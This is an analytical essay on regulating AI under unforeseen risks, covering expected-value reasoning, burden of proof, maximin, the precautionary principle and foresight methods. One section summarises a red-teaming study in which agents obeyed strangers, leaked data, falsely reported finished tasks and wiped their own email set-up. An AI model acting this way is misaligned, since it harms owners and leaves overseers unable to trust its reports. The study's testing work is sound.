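DiGiovanni replaces the single expected value with what he calls unawareness-inclusive expected value. It takes five steps:

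1. List the outcomes you can think of, and add a catch-all for everything you can't.
2. Break each outcome into more specific versions, because something like "AI takes over" could describe a huge range of futures. For the catch-all, you can only make rough guesses.
3. Give each version a value.
4. Instead of choosing one set of probabilities for these versions, keep every set that is reasonable given your evidence, and work out the policy's expected value under each of them.
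5. Call one policy better than another only if its expected value is higher under every set of probabilities. If it is higher under some and lower under others, you can't compare the two.

Suppose a government is deciding whether to require licences for large AI models, and measures the effects against doing nothing. The effects it can foresee add up to a benefit of 100. One reasonable set of probabilities puts the unforeseen effects at +50, and another puts them at −300:

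100 + 50 = 150

100 − 300 = −200

Licensing is better than doing nothing under the first set but worse under the second, so the government can't say which is better. A more careful estimate of the 100 won't help unless the figure changes a lot.

The catch-all is a problem, but so are guesses about futures that people have already imagined. DiGiovanni gives the example of research on keeping AI systems under control. He scores the outcomes on a rough numerical scale and shows that the overall result can depend on a single guess about the value of a future in which well-meaning humans stay in charge. The research does good if that future is worth 2, but does harm if it is worth 0.2.

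DiGiovanni thinks the range of reasonable guesses is very wide, partly because people don't discover considerations at random. They notice things that interest them or that their friends are talking about, so the effects they know of may be a biased sample of the whole. The Good-Turing estimate has a similar problem with incident reports. People trying to do good on a large scale have also repeatedly discovered considerations that made a good plan look bad, and DiGiovanni expects more.

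### Do the unforeseen effects cancel out?

The most natural reply is that we should treat unforeseen effects as cancelling out if we have no idea whether they are good or bad. The government would then count only the foreseen benefit of 100 and issue the licences. DiGiovanni attributes versions of this reply to William MacAskill and Nate Soares.

He answers that not knowing which way the effects point is different from knowing that they are evenly balanced. If the government finds out that licensing would have a bad side effect that nobody had considered, it should probably become somewhat more pessimistic about the side effects it hasn't discovered. If so, those undiscovered effects no longer cancel out exactly, and it is unclear how far the balance has shifted.

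Suppose two policies look equally good, and we then learn that one of them will save an extra life. That is enough reason to prefer that policy if the unforeseen effects really cancel out, but not if the policies can't be compared, because one life is tiny next to the range of possible unforeseen effects. Most people would choose the policy that saves the extra life. DiGiovanni can agree that they should, but he would say they can't justify the choice by claiming that its total consequences are better.

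Other critics say the argument proves too much. Richard Ngo points out that people are also unaware of many things in everyday life, yet nobody concludes that they can't choose a career or a doctor. DiGiovanni replies that in ordinary decisions people understand fairly well how things work and have often succeeded before, so the gaps in their knowledge don't usually change the decision. Effects on the whole future are much harder to understand, and nobody has a record of predicting them. This distinction is reasonable, but it depends heavily on where ordinary decisions end.

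Other critics reject the first premise. Richard Chappell and Andreas Mogensen, for example, think that some actions are so obviously better for the world than others that an argument to the contrary must contain a mistake. DiGiovanni says that we can't just see which action has better total consequences, because we would have to weigh up a huge number of effects. *A challenge to Premise 1 of the unawareness argument* (2026), an entry in a competition for critiques of the argument, suggests that if what matters is what a better-informed judge would conclude, people may be able to work that out indirectly, without weighing the consequences themselves. Patients do something like this when they trust a specialist's choice of drug. However, they can ask the specialist, while the better-informed judge is hypothetical.

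### Can adaptive strategies escape the problem?

A government can pilot a policy before committing to it permanently, much as a company can release a model in stages. It can also save money and do research until it knows more.

A simple example shows how much this can help. Suppose a policy's unforeseen effects will turn out to be worth either +10 or −10, and ignore everything else. If the government runs a pilot first, it loses a little time, so a good policy is worth only 9. But it can abandon a bad one after losing 2. The expected values, compared with doing nothing, are:

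| Chance that the effects are good | Adopt at once | Pilot first |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −8 | −0.9 |
| 20% | −6 | 0.2 |
| 80% | 6 | 6.8 |

If every reasonable probability lies between 20% and 80%, the government can't say whether adopting the policy at once is better than doing nothing. But a pilot is better than either across that whole range. The government can stop the bad effects, so good ones don't have to cancel them out.

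If 10% is also reasonable, the pilot is no longer clearly better than doing nothing. Like staged releases, pilots also miss harms that appear late or only on a large scale. They therefore work well for effects that show up quickly and can be reversed, but poorly for effects on people a thousand years from now.

DiGiovanni says that people who think they can justify cautious strategies without arbitrary guesses should pursue them, but he doubts that they can. Even saving money has side effects, since the money might have paid for something urgent. A government that spends five years on research may also end up with different priorities, which could make its later decisions worse by the standards it has today.

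### Is this an objection to general measures or to all policy?

DiGiovanni's conclusion applies to every choice between two actions. If it rules out judging that a general measure is better for the world, it also rules out judging that a targeted measure or doing nothing is better. A critic can't use it to argue that governments should stop preparing for unforeseen AI harms and concentrate on voice-cloning fraud, because a law against fraud also affects the distant future.

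But the conclusion is only about what is best for everyone over all time, and governments usually have narrower aims. A health minister, for example, may want fewer people in her country to die over the next 20 years. DiGiovanni accepts that people can compare options when they understand what determines the results on the scale they care about and have a record of success in similar situations. Keeping paper copies of hospital records passes that test, and so do many ordinary laws. A worldwide pause in AI development is less likely to pass, because nobody has tried one and its supporters often defend it by its effects on the long-term future. Some general measures pass the test and some don't, and the same is true of targeted measures.

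DiGiovanni thinks that values such as honesty and compassion can guide us even if we have no idea which policies are best for the world as a whole. A government can also buy the lifeboats because it has decided that it owes its citizens some protection.

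## Who should bear the burden of proof when the harm cannot be stated?

Governments can take cheap precautions without much argument. Restricting AI is expensive, so people who would lose by it want to know what danger the restriction guards against. If nobody has thought of that danger yet, the two sides can't argue about the evidence in the usual way, so they argue about who has to prove what.

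Lawyers split the burden of proof into two duties. The burden of production is the duty to bring evidence. The burden of persuasion determines who loses if the evidence doesn't settle the matter. A company with a new medicine bears both, since it has to run the trials and can't sell the medicine if they are inconclusive. A company with a new chair can usually just sell it, and a regulator who wants it off the market has to show that it is dangerous.

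Neither the developer of an AI model nor its opponents can prove whether it has dangers that nobody has imagined. Whoever bears the burden of persuasion therefore always loses, so choosing who bears it amounts to choosing whether to allow the technology.

### An argument about responsible scaling policies

Two people argued about this in October 2023 in the comments on a post on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about AI. The post was by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had helped develop the idea of responsible scaling policies. In such a policy, an AI company says in advance which dangerous abilities it will test for, what protection each one requires, and when it would have to pause. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, Christiano (2023) argued that very good policies of this kind might cut the risk of catastrophe tenfold, partly because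 people would probably see signs of danger first. He asked critics to focus on "concrete ways in which they fail to manage risk".

A reader asked whether "an unknown unknown causes a catastrophe" was concrete enough. The reader thought it was reason enough to stop either way, unless someone could clearly show that building slightly larger models would help with safety. Under Anthropic's policy, some of its future models would need a positive case that they were safe. The reader expected this to be inadequate if it meant only that the company had solved every problem it knew about and didn't expect more.

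The reader compared this to "training on the test set". If a student sees the exam questions beforehand, full marks don't show that she knows the subject. Similarly, a company that finds ten faults, fixes them and tests for the same ten again has learned little about any faults it hasn't found. The reader suggested that researchers might keep some known problems secret to check whether safety methods also solved problems their designers had not been told about.

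Christiano replied that unknown unknowns were "a totally valid basis for concern", but that nobody could "move the burden of proof by fiat". People who wanted governments or companies to act had to convince them that an unknown danger could cause a catastrophe before a lab would stop. He wasn't defending companies' existing level of caution. He saw a small but real risk even below the threshold at which Anthropic's policy required stricter safeguards, and would have voted to lower that threshold. But he thought the public could examine a specific promise in a way that it couldn't examine "we'll be safe".

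The reader still preferred a vague but cautious policy to a concrete, overconfident one, provided countries could coordinate. Otherwise regulators would adapt only to problems for which they had concrete evidence.

The reader is right that solving every known problem doesn't show that a model is safe. Better testing can't change that, because it follows from logic. But this justifies stopping only if the unforeseen danger is large enough to outweigh the losses from stopping, and nobody has a reliable estimate of its size. Christiano's demand for persuasion is therefore reasonable as well as politically realistic. Evidence can sometimes persuade even if nobody can name the danger. For example, if users keep finding serious faults within a week of each release, a government has good reason to trust the company's next safety tests less.

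Others in the same debate wanted to put the burden on developers, because developers understand their systems best and because the makers of bridges and toys already have to ensure that their products are safe. Their opponents replied that society would have lost a huge amount of innovation if it had treated every earlier technology this way. The comparison with toys is weaker than it looks, because a toymaker tests for known dangers such as sharp edges, lead paint and parts that a child could choke on, but does not have to show that a toy is free of dangers nobody has imagined.

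In another reply under the post, Christiano proposed an easier standard. Regulators don't have to classify every system correctly, as long as their tests flag more than 90% of the systems that really are unsafe. This would be a big improvement on having no tests, but regulators couldn't tell whether they had achieved it. Suppose that 20 of the next 100 models are dangerous, ten in ways people have thought of and ten in ways nobody has. The tests catch nine of the ten familiar cases and none of the unfamiliar ones:

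What the regulator can count: 9 ÷ 10 = 90%

What the tests actually catch: 9 ÷ 20 = 45%

### The least bad worst case

People who can't say how likely a catastrophe is may still want to avoid the worst. The maximin rule, which Kolt also draws on, lets them do so by picking the option with the least bad worst outcome. Suppose a government is deciding whether to restrict powerful AI and scores the results like this:

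| | AI turns out safe | AI turns out dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | 100 | −1,000 |
| Restrict | 20 | −50 |

The worst result of allowing AI is −1,000 and the worst result of restricting it is −50, so a government that follows maximin will restrict it. A government that goes by expected value also needs *p*, the probability that AI is dangerous. The two options are equally good when:

100(1 − *p*) − 1,000*p* = 20(1 − *p*) − 50*p*

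This gives a break-even *p* of about 8%, below which allowing AI has the higher expected value. The usual objection to maximin is that it favours restriction even if *p* is one in a billion.

Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, avoids this objection in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024) by applying maximin only where the chance of catastrophe is more than trivial. He asks readers to imagine that government scientists think a new technology could do enormous harm but can't say exactly how likely that is. He thinks only a radical libertarian would wait for exact figures. Governments already act on pandemics and climate change without them. He therefore prefers regulation to waiting, and calls California's vetoed bill SB 1047 a small step in the right direction.

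This version is more sensible, but a government has to know something about the probability to tell whether it is trivial, and maximin was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary. Maximin also gives a government no reason to stop at a modest bill. If a complete ban would make the worst case even slightly less bad, the government has to prefer the ban, no matter how much worse off it leaves people in ordinary years.

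### Are extinction forecasts good enough for policy?

Tokson was replying to Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), an essay published that July. They distrust such forecasts because forecasters have only their own judgement to go on, with no similar past events to count and no reliable theory like the one scientists partly rely on for asteroid impacts.

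Estimates of the risk from AI vary widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median for people with strong forecasting records was 0.38%. Even among the AI experts, a quarter said 0.25% or less and a quarter said 12% or more. The participants had spent months trying to persuade each other, and few had changed their minds.

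A forecaster's good track record doesn't help much in judging their estimates of very unlikely harms. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, and the other never gives a figure below 1%. The second could overstate a one-in-a-million danger ten-thousandfold, but on a standard scoring rule it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably who was better. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, defends probabilities because they let people see who has predicted AI progress accurately. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this for milestones such as test scores, which come often enough for people to check the forecasts.

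On one view, the burden of proof falls on those who want restrictions, because the state in a liberal democracy shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that stops a company from publishing a model for anyone to download would therefore owe the company a better explanation than a guess.

Tokson answers that this principle would invalidate a huge number of existing laws. He also denies that the forecasts are baseless. People can divide the danger into parts, use precedents to estimate the probability of each, and multiply the probabilities. AI already beats humans at chess and Go, which helps in judging whether it will surpass them generally. Existing systems sometimes pursue the wrong goal, like one that was supposed to sort data quickly and deleted it instead. And humans have driven many less capable species to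 extinction.

Precedents like these make the danger more believable, but multiplying them doesn't give a precise answer. Suppose one expert puts the three parts at 50%, 20% and 30%, and another puts them at 20%, 5% and 5%:

0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 3%

0.2 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.05%

The first total is 60 times the second, although neither expert has said anything absurd. Tokson also relies on a survey in which, he says, most AI experts gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or an equivalent outcome. In the large survey that the research group AI Impacts released in January 2024, between 38% and 51% did so, depending on the question's wording. Narayanan and Kapoor add that people who worry about AI may have been more likely to respond.

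Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the risk estimates are poor, but a government that can't tell 0.05% from 3% has no grounds for treating the danger as zero. Their own claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction is also uncertain, since nobody has a track record of predicting that either. Without that claim, their case for leaving developers alone rests mostly on a political principle about freedom. Governments should ask, as Narayanan and Kapoor suggest, whether a policy would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible, but they should also ask whether it would be enough if the risk were high.

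### Maximin without a list of harms

Tokson, Narayanan and Kapoor argue about human extinction caused by AI, a known unknown that people have described for decades. When nobody can name the harm, Tokson has no component estimates to multiply and no expert warnings to rely on. Narayanan and Kapoor do consider that a forecaster's whole model may be wrong, but they point out that no model can calculate the probability of its own error, so any allowance for that error has to be a guess.

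Maximin has a different problem. It needs a worst case for every option, including restriction. Winter and Bullock suggest one, which is that powerful AI might have prevented a nuclear war or a pandemic. Adding such a pandemic to the earlier table changes the answer:

| | AI turns out safe | AI turns out dangerous | A pandemic that AI could have stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 100 | −1,000 | 50 |
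| Restrict | 20 | −50 | −1,200 |

The worst result of restriction is now −1,200, so a government that follows maximin will allow AI. If someone then thinks of an even worse result of allowing it, the government will switch back to restriction. This is a bad way to make policy, because the choice depends on who has imagined the most terrible outcome so far.

The government could add a column for everything that nobody has imagined. But something unimaginably bad might follow from either choice, so both would have the same worst case and maximin wouldn't favor either. The government could break the tie by comparing the second-worst outcomes, but those would be harms that somebody had named, so the unimagined ones wouldn't affect the decision.

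Some scholars reach a similar position by treating extinction as infinitely bad, so that even a tiny chance of it outweighs any finite benefit. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the loss from wrongly disbelieving would be infinite. Winter and Bullock accept the argument in theory, but think the benefits of AI may be as "infinite" as the risks. If allowing AI and restricting it both carry some chance of an infinite loss, a government can't use this calculation to choose between them.

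### Strong and weak precaution

The precautionary principle is a family of rules under which a lack of proof of harm does not justify delaying protection. Under the mild version, which governments adopted at the Rio Earth Summit in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty does not justify postponing cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. The mild version does not specify who has to prove what. The strong version puts the whole burden of proof on developers, and it is the main concern of critics of policies with no limit.

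Winter and Bullock call the strong version "simply bad policy" because it ignores the harm regulation might do. Their example is nuclear power, which they say governments arguably overregulated. Hundreds of thousands of people have probably died early from air pollution that cheaper nuclear power could have prevented. Few supporters of the rules would have listed those deaths as a possible harm, so a policy meant to protect people from unforeseen harm can also cause it.

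They also doubt that restrictions in democracies would make a catastrophe less likely, because authoritarian states would continue the research. This objection is stronger against some restrictions than others. Christiano thinks a lasting, well-enforced global pause that also covered computing hardware would reduce the risk considerably, though he recognises it would be costly and hard to achieve. He is much less sure about a pause on large training runs in the West alone, which might push development into countries with laxer rules.

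Winter and Bullock have fewer objections to the European Union's version of the precautionary principle, which weighs the costs of regulating against the costs of not regulating. But it is hard to see how anyone could weigh a harm that nobody has imagined. The European Commission's 2000 guidance says that officials should invoke the principle only after identifying potentially dangerous effects, so on that reading, even one of the best-known official versions requires something close to a named danger.

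Winter and Bullock prefer to start from the observation that new technologies have usually benefited society in the long run. This is a fair reason not to treat novelty itself as a threat, but it is weaker evidence about disasters too rare to show up in the record. A long run of good results can also make people careless. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986. Those successes were part of the reason engineers discounted warnings about its safety.

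### Rules that require evidence

Casper and colleagues, who are computer scientists, propose a middle course. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with AI, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. Banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They accept that ignorance can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to introduce process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing evidence.

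They list 15 goals for such rules. For example, governments could require developers to register frontier models, let outsiders assess them, monitor them after release, document how to shut them down, and report serious incidents. These duties don't depend on any particular danger. Developers would bear the burden of production, but they wouldn't automatically lose the right to release a model if the evidence was inconclusive.

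One good reason to give developers this duty is that they control most of the evidence. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, a chatbot that sometimes threatened its users. Casper and colleagues say that Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on what had caused them. They also quote legal advice that warns companies about engineers who put safety concerns in emails, which an opposing lawyer could use in court. If governments wait for companies to volunteer evidence of danger, companies will never record some of it.

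By Casper and colleagues' count, the European Union had fully met nine of the 15 goals in early 2025 and partly met five more. Britain and America had each fully met only one, by setting up a government institute to study AI. California and New York have since passed laws that require frontier developers to publish their policies on catastrophic risk.

Some of the 15 rules would address unforeseen harms much better than others. A risk assessment mostly covers risks that its author has thought of. Incident reports, monitoring after release and protection for whistleblowers are more promising, because people can report something strange before anyone understands it. But a form that lists only familiar harms may miss the most useful reports. Completed paperwork can also make officials feel safer than they are, since people tend to record what they already know how to measure.

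Casper and colleagues admit that the rules would be a burden, but think it would be a light one because the largest developers have already promised to do many of these things. They call the cost of making the wrong company register a model "practically negligible". That is plausible for a single form, but fifteen sets of duties would cost more, as Howell, who complains about the overhead of risk management, would probably point out. A threshold based on a model's cost could also miss a cheap but capable model like DeepSeek's, although that would leave the government no worse off than having no register.

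Another objection is that the information would lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the evidence persuaded policymakers, and that a democracy shouldn't protect itself from information. A sceptic might answer that officials won't respond calmly to the first alarming reports. That is a reasonable worry about how governments would use the information, but withholding it is unlikely to make officials respond more calmly.

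### Has the demand for proof served delay?

Casper and colleagues warn that industries have often called for more evidence in order to put off regulation. They present three similar statements, from a cancer doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and a 2024 letter in which members of Congress opposed SB 1047. They also quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who came to regard the demand for scientific proof as "a formula for inaction and delay".

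This history is a good reason to ask who benefits from waiting. Casper and colleagues point out that a 2024 article calling for evidence-based AI policy had 17 authors, five of whom had industry ties that the article didn't disclose. But people who honestly doubt thin evidence would use much the same words as people who want to stall, so the resemblance doesn't show that the doubts are wrong.

Tobacco is also a poor guide to harms that nobody can name. The US Surgeon General concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer, a year before the doctor testified. The industry was therefore disputing evidence about a specific disease, and no such evidence exists for an unforeseen harm.

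People who ask for more evidence are sometimes right. In 1977 American regulators proposed to ban saccharin, an artificial sweetener, because it had caused bladder cancer in rats. Congress blocked the ban, required a warning label and ordered more research. Scientists later found that saccharin caused the cancers in a way that didn't apply to humans, and Congress dropped the label in 2000. Congress's initial response was close to what Casper and colleagues recommend when the science is unsettled, although it worked partly because researchers knew which disease to study.

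### Burdens that a developer can meet

No developer could prove that a model has no unknown dangers, so requiring that proof would amount to a ban. But a government can set conditions that a developer can pass or fail. It could ask the company to show that it can withdraw a model, that its staff would notice strange behaviour, or that outside testers can find deliberately planted faults. Some safety researchers want a more demanding test, in which developers show that they understand a model well enough to know if other tests have missed something. Probably no developer could pass that test today, so requiring it now might also amount to a ban.

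Officials can decide how strict to be based on what they know about the model, including how many people will use it, how much it differs from earlier models and whether the company can take it back. The case for checking a model before release is stronger if anyone will be able to download it. The company may disagree, but it can at least examine and dispute the reason, which is much of what Narayanan and Kapoor ask of a government that restricts people's freedom.

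These conditions could justify delaying a particular release, but not halting AI development altogether. To justify a halt, a government has to point to a danger someone has described, such as humans losing control of AI, and defend its view of how likely that is.

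## How far can foresight turn unknown unknowns into known ones?

If a government must be able to describe a danger before it imposes strict rules, it has good reason to look for dangers that nobody has described yet. Foresight is organised work to imagine and examine possible futures, without claiming to predict which will occur. When foresight uncovers an unknown unknown, the danger becomes a known unknown, and people can start to debate how likely it is and what to do about it.

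Foresight methods differ in what they add to the list of known dangers. Scenario writers try to add new catastrophes, which insurers can then price. Safety engineers start with disasters already on the list and work out new ways they could happen. Testers use a real AI system until something goes wrong, then record it.

### A radioactive bomb in Atlanta

The US Treasury runs a programme that shares the cost of terrorist attacks with insurers. In 2024 it asked the insurers to imagine an attack of a kind that has never happened in any city. In the scenario, a car bomb explodes at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday and scatters radioactive caesium, which a light wind carries about ten kilometres to the northeast. The insurers had to estimate what they would pay for damaged property, lost business and medical treatment for workers in the area.

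Carpenter and colleagues want insurers to do this for frontier AI, again and again and for many kinds of catastrophe. They call the process dark speculation. They divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those that somebody has imagined, and those that "God alone knows". The process goes like this:

1. An agency, which could be a government body, a charity or an insurer, writes a detailed story about an AI catastrophe.
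2. Underwriters, whose job is to put a price on risks, estimate how likely the catastrophe is and how much it would cost.
3. Meanwhile, the underwriters update their estimates for catastrophes that have really happened.
4. The agency combines all the estimates into a figure for expected losses.
5. It publishes the story and the estimates, then writes a new story.

In its exercise, the Treasury asked insurers only how much they would lose in the attack, not how likely the attack was, which is usually the harder question.

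Carpenter and colleagues want the stories to be detailed because details show where somebody could step in. In one of their examples, a terrorist uses an AI model to help make a nerve agent and spreads it on the New York subway. The story suggests that someone could watch for suspicious requests to AI models, and that security agencies could check laboratories and warn passengers. An official would learn much less about what to do from a one-line warning about AI and chemical weapons.

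Neither story started out as an unknown unknown, though. People had worried about radioactive bombs for decades, and a Japanese cult released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. In Steele and Stefánsson's terms, the stories refine dangers that were already on the list. To show that dark speculation can also add new dangers, somebody would have to use it to produce a story that surprised the experts.

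### Speculation compared with history

The alternative of estimating future losses from past ones can miss disasters worse than any on record. A coastal town takes this risk if it builds its sea wall only as high as its worst recorded flood. The writer Nassim Taleb uses the term "Lucretius problem", after the Roman poet, for the mistake of assuming that nothing can be worse than what has already happened.

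Carpenter and colleagues use a simple insurance model to work out what such an analyst misses. In the model, catastrophes occur at random, at a steady average rate, and each causes a loss of random size. The expected loss per year is therefore the average number of catastrophes per year multiplied by the average loss from each.

Suppose that AI has caused two catastrophes in ten years, with an average loss of $5 billion:

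0.2 × $5 billion = $1 billion a year

Suppose also that the agency has written a story about a catastrophe that hasn't happened, and the underwriters think it has a 2% chance of happening each year and would cost $100 billion:

0.02 × $100 billion = $2 billion a year

The total is $3 billion a year. Carpenter and colleagues call this kind of total the "process-knowable risk estimate", because it covers everything that people have either seen or imagined. An analyst who relies on history alone would say $1 billion. She may also pick up some of the imagined risk by chance, perhaps from a newspaper. If she notices a quarter of it, her estimate is $1.5 billion, and she falls short by:

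(1 − 0.25) × $2 billion = $1.5 billion

Carpenter and colleagues call this shortfall her bias, but they measure it against their own estimate, and the true risk could be different. If the true chance of the imagined catastrophe is 0.1% a year, the true total is $1.1 billion. In that case, the analyst who looked only at history is nearly right, and the speculators' figure is almost three times too high.

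In their main comparison, Carpenter and colleagues assume that the other analyst can't estimate the imagined catastrophes better than the speculators can. They also assume that underwriters' mistakes about the size of losses average out to zero, so it isn't surprising that speculation does better. The result comes from a mathematical model, not from a trial in which underwriters priced AI catastrophes and someone checked their accuracy. Carpenter and colleagues themselves say that the best way to find out whether the process is useless is to try it.

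In the model, speculation has its largest advantage in the early rounds, and a smaller one if other analysts are learning about the same dangers anyway. That seems right, since a government that has never thought about AI catastrophes will probably learn more from its first ten stories than from its hundredth.

Carpenter and colleagues deliberately leave gradual losses out of the estimate, such as AI slowly making people worse at reasoning. The estimate also omits catastrophes that nobody can foresee. It treats catastrophes as independent, although Carpenter and colleagues accept that real attacks often come in clusters after somebody discovers a new weakness. They also recognise the danger of overconfidence. An agency that has priced 200 stories might conclude that it has covered nearly everything, and so be less aware of how much is missing than someone who had never tried.

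### Why separate the writers from the underwriters?

A good scenario writer may come to believe her own story. Carpenter and colleagues therefore want separate underwriters to estimate the probabilities, because they can treat each story with suspicion.

This matters most for what they call a red line event, a catastrophe whose expected cost would lead a regulator to ban or delay AI. Suppose a story describes a war that would do $1,000 trillion of damage. The expected loss is $100 billion a year if the underwriters put the war's annual chance at one in ten thousand, but only $100 million a year if they put it at one in ten million. The regulator's decision may depend almost entirely on which probability the underwriters choose.

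Underwriters' habitual scepticism doesn't make them accurate. They can price house fires because they have records of past claims, but they have no such records for imagined catastrophes. Narayanan and Kapoor found the same problem with forecasts of human extinction. If the underwriters panic along with the writers, speculation could lead to a ban that a less imaginative analyst would have avoided, as Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge.

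They also suggest that the agency stop when another round would cost more than it is worth. That worth can include the value of finding ways to prevent the harm, as well as the value of a better estimate. But to apply this rule, the agency has to guess how much it would learn from a story that nobody has thought of yet. It could at least count how many of its latest stories are of a type that no earlier round produced, a method roughly similar to the Good-Turing estimate.

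Publishing the stories has risks too. A terrorist might get ideas from them. An AI system trying to escape human control might choose a harm that wasn't in any of the stories, because people would be less prepared for it. Carpenter and colleagues suggest keeping some stories secret, though this would leave fewer people to spot mistakes in them.

### Finding failures in a diagram

AI companies already look for new dangers, but mostly by asking people to think of them. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, notes that some frontier developers' safety frameworks mention workshops, discussions and expert forecasts, but that none describes a structured method in detail. Without one, workshop participants identify only the dangers they happen to think of.

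Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which engineers use for aircraft, cars and railways, relies less on inspiration. It treats an accident as a failure to control a system, which can happen even if no part breaks.

Suppose that a hospital has an AI agent that orders medicines, and a pharmacist who can block its orders. The analysis has four stages:

1. The hospital lists the losses it wants to avoid, such as a patient's death, and the conditions that could lead to them, such as a patient getting the wrong dose.
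2. It draws a diagram of who controls what. Doctors instruct the agent, the agent sends orders, and the pharmacist can block them. The diagram also shows what information each of them gets back.
3. It takes each control action in turn and asks how it could be unsafe.
4. It works out what could cause each unsafe action.

The third stage uses the same four questions every time. For the pharmacist's power to block orders, they might produce these answers:

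| Question | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| What if she doesn't act? | A wrong dose reaches the patient |
| What if she acts when she shouldn't? | A patient goes without a medicine he needs |
| What if she acts at the wrong time? | She blocks the order after a nurse has given the dose |
| What if she acts for too long or too short a time? | She blocks the agent for an hour, but the fault lasts all day |

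At the fourth stage, somebody might realise that the pharmacist would miss a wrong dose because her screen shows only the name of the medicine, or because she has stopped reading the orders after approving 300 correct ones in a row. The agent, the screen and the pharmacist could each look fine when tested separately.

A system with 30 control actions gives 120 questions, and someone has to answer them all. Mylius thinks language models could do part of this work. A diagram like this might also have exposed the fault in Epic's sepsis tool, because it would have shown that doctors' prescriptions were feeding into the tool's predictions.

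There is some evidence that the method finds problems that other people miss. In a pilot at Google, two engineers worked part-time for five months applying STPA to the reliability of a service. According to Google's published account, they found defects, and doing the analysis earlier would probably have let the company prevent at least four major incidents. But this is a judgement about what would have happened, so it is vulnerable to hindsight bias, and the pilot was about reliability rather than dangerous AI.

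Mylius's demonstration on an AI system follows one of 18 hazards. It shows that the method can identify plausible failures, and he claims only that it can find causes unstructured methods may miss.

STPA can't find a loss that nobody lists at the first stage. If the hospital lists deaths and lawsuits but doesn't think of young doctors forgetting how to prescribe, none of the 120 questions will be about that. The analysis will also miss any connection that the diagram leaves out. So STPA is best at finding unimagined causes of harms that people already fear. That is still very useful, because many of AI's surprises have caused familiar kinds of damage.

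### Two weeks with six AI agents

In exploratory red-teaming, people try to make a system fail without working through a fixed list of faults. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up six AI agents that could send emails, chat, store files, remember past conversations and run commands on their own isolated machines. Each agent had an owner, but other people could also talk to it. Twenty AI researchers used the agents for two weeks, sometimes making ordinary requests and sometimes trying to break them.

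The researchers found at least ten significant security breaches. Agents followed strangers' instructions, gave away private information, and used up computing resources without detecting it. Some reported finishing tasks that they hadn't. One passed unsafe instructions to another agent unprompted.

The most instructive failure came when Shapira and colleagues were testing whether an agent would keep a secret from its owner at a researcher's request. The agent didn't reveal the secret itself. But when the researcher pressed it to delete the email containing the secret, it wiped its own email set-up, which the owner then had to reinstall. The email was still in the online mailbox. The test was not designed to find out whether an agent would wipe its email set-up to protect a stranger's secret.

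They also had a pleasant surprise. Without being told to, two agents discussed a researcher who had asked both of them for the same thing. One had refused, and it warned the other that the request looked like an attempt at manipulation. The two agents agreed to be more careful.

In Carpenter and colleagues' terms, events like these can go straight from what God alone knows to what people have observed, without anyone imagining them first. Here that happened in a laboratory, where the loss was an email account. Open-ended testing also helps answer the complaint that companies test their models only for problems they have already fixed.

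Shapira and colleagues say the approach suits "unknown unknowns" because a single example is enough to show that a failure is possible. Because it relies on single examples, the study can't show how often such failures happen. A failed attack also proves little, since several researchers tried and failed to impersonate an agent's owner before someone succeeded.

Most of the failures were also of known kinds. Security experts had warned for years about impersonation, leaks and hidden instructions, so the study mostly showed what forms these take when an agent has an email account and a memory. The set-up was early and rather buggy, and models have improved since. Shapira and colleagues expect better engineering to fix some of the problems. They are less hopeful about others, because a language model processes its instructions and everything else as one stream of text, with no reliable way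 of identifying whose orders it should follow.

Like staged release, red-teaming works best for failures that show up quickly and on a small scale. Somebody present also has to recognise them as failures.

### Britain's AI 2030 scenarios

Governments more often use scenarios, which are stories about how the world might look in several years. A good example is *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) by GO-Science, the British government's science office. GO-Science consulted more than 70 experts for this and a related paper, partly to prepare for Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023.

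Its staff began with 27 uncertainties about AI and grouped them into five:

- how capable AI becomes
- who owns it and who can get access to it
- how safe it is
- how much people use it
- how well countries cooperate

They then gave each of the five two extreme outcomes, such as high or low capability. That made 32 possible combinations:

2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32

They threw out combinations that seemed implausible or incoherent, which left 13. Experts voted on these to help choose the final five:

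| Scenario | The world in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Anyone can get highly capable but unpredictable models, and both accidents and misuse do serious harm |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Big firms control capable but specialised systems, which start to replace workers, and the public is angry |
| AI "Wild West" | Many different groups run moderately capable systems, and tools for crime spread |
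| Advanced AI on a Knife Edge | Very capable general systems are everywhere, and one may be too general for anyone to test fully |
| AI Disappoints | Progress is slower than many people expected, and investors lose interest |

GO-Science stresses that the five scenarios are not predictions and that the real future will probably contain parts of all of them. It left out new British government policies so that officials could try their own. Officials can work backwards from a future they want, check how a policy would perform in each scenario, or test their plans against sudden shocks. Some planners also use scenarios to work out what capabilities a government would need in a crisis.

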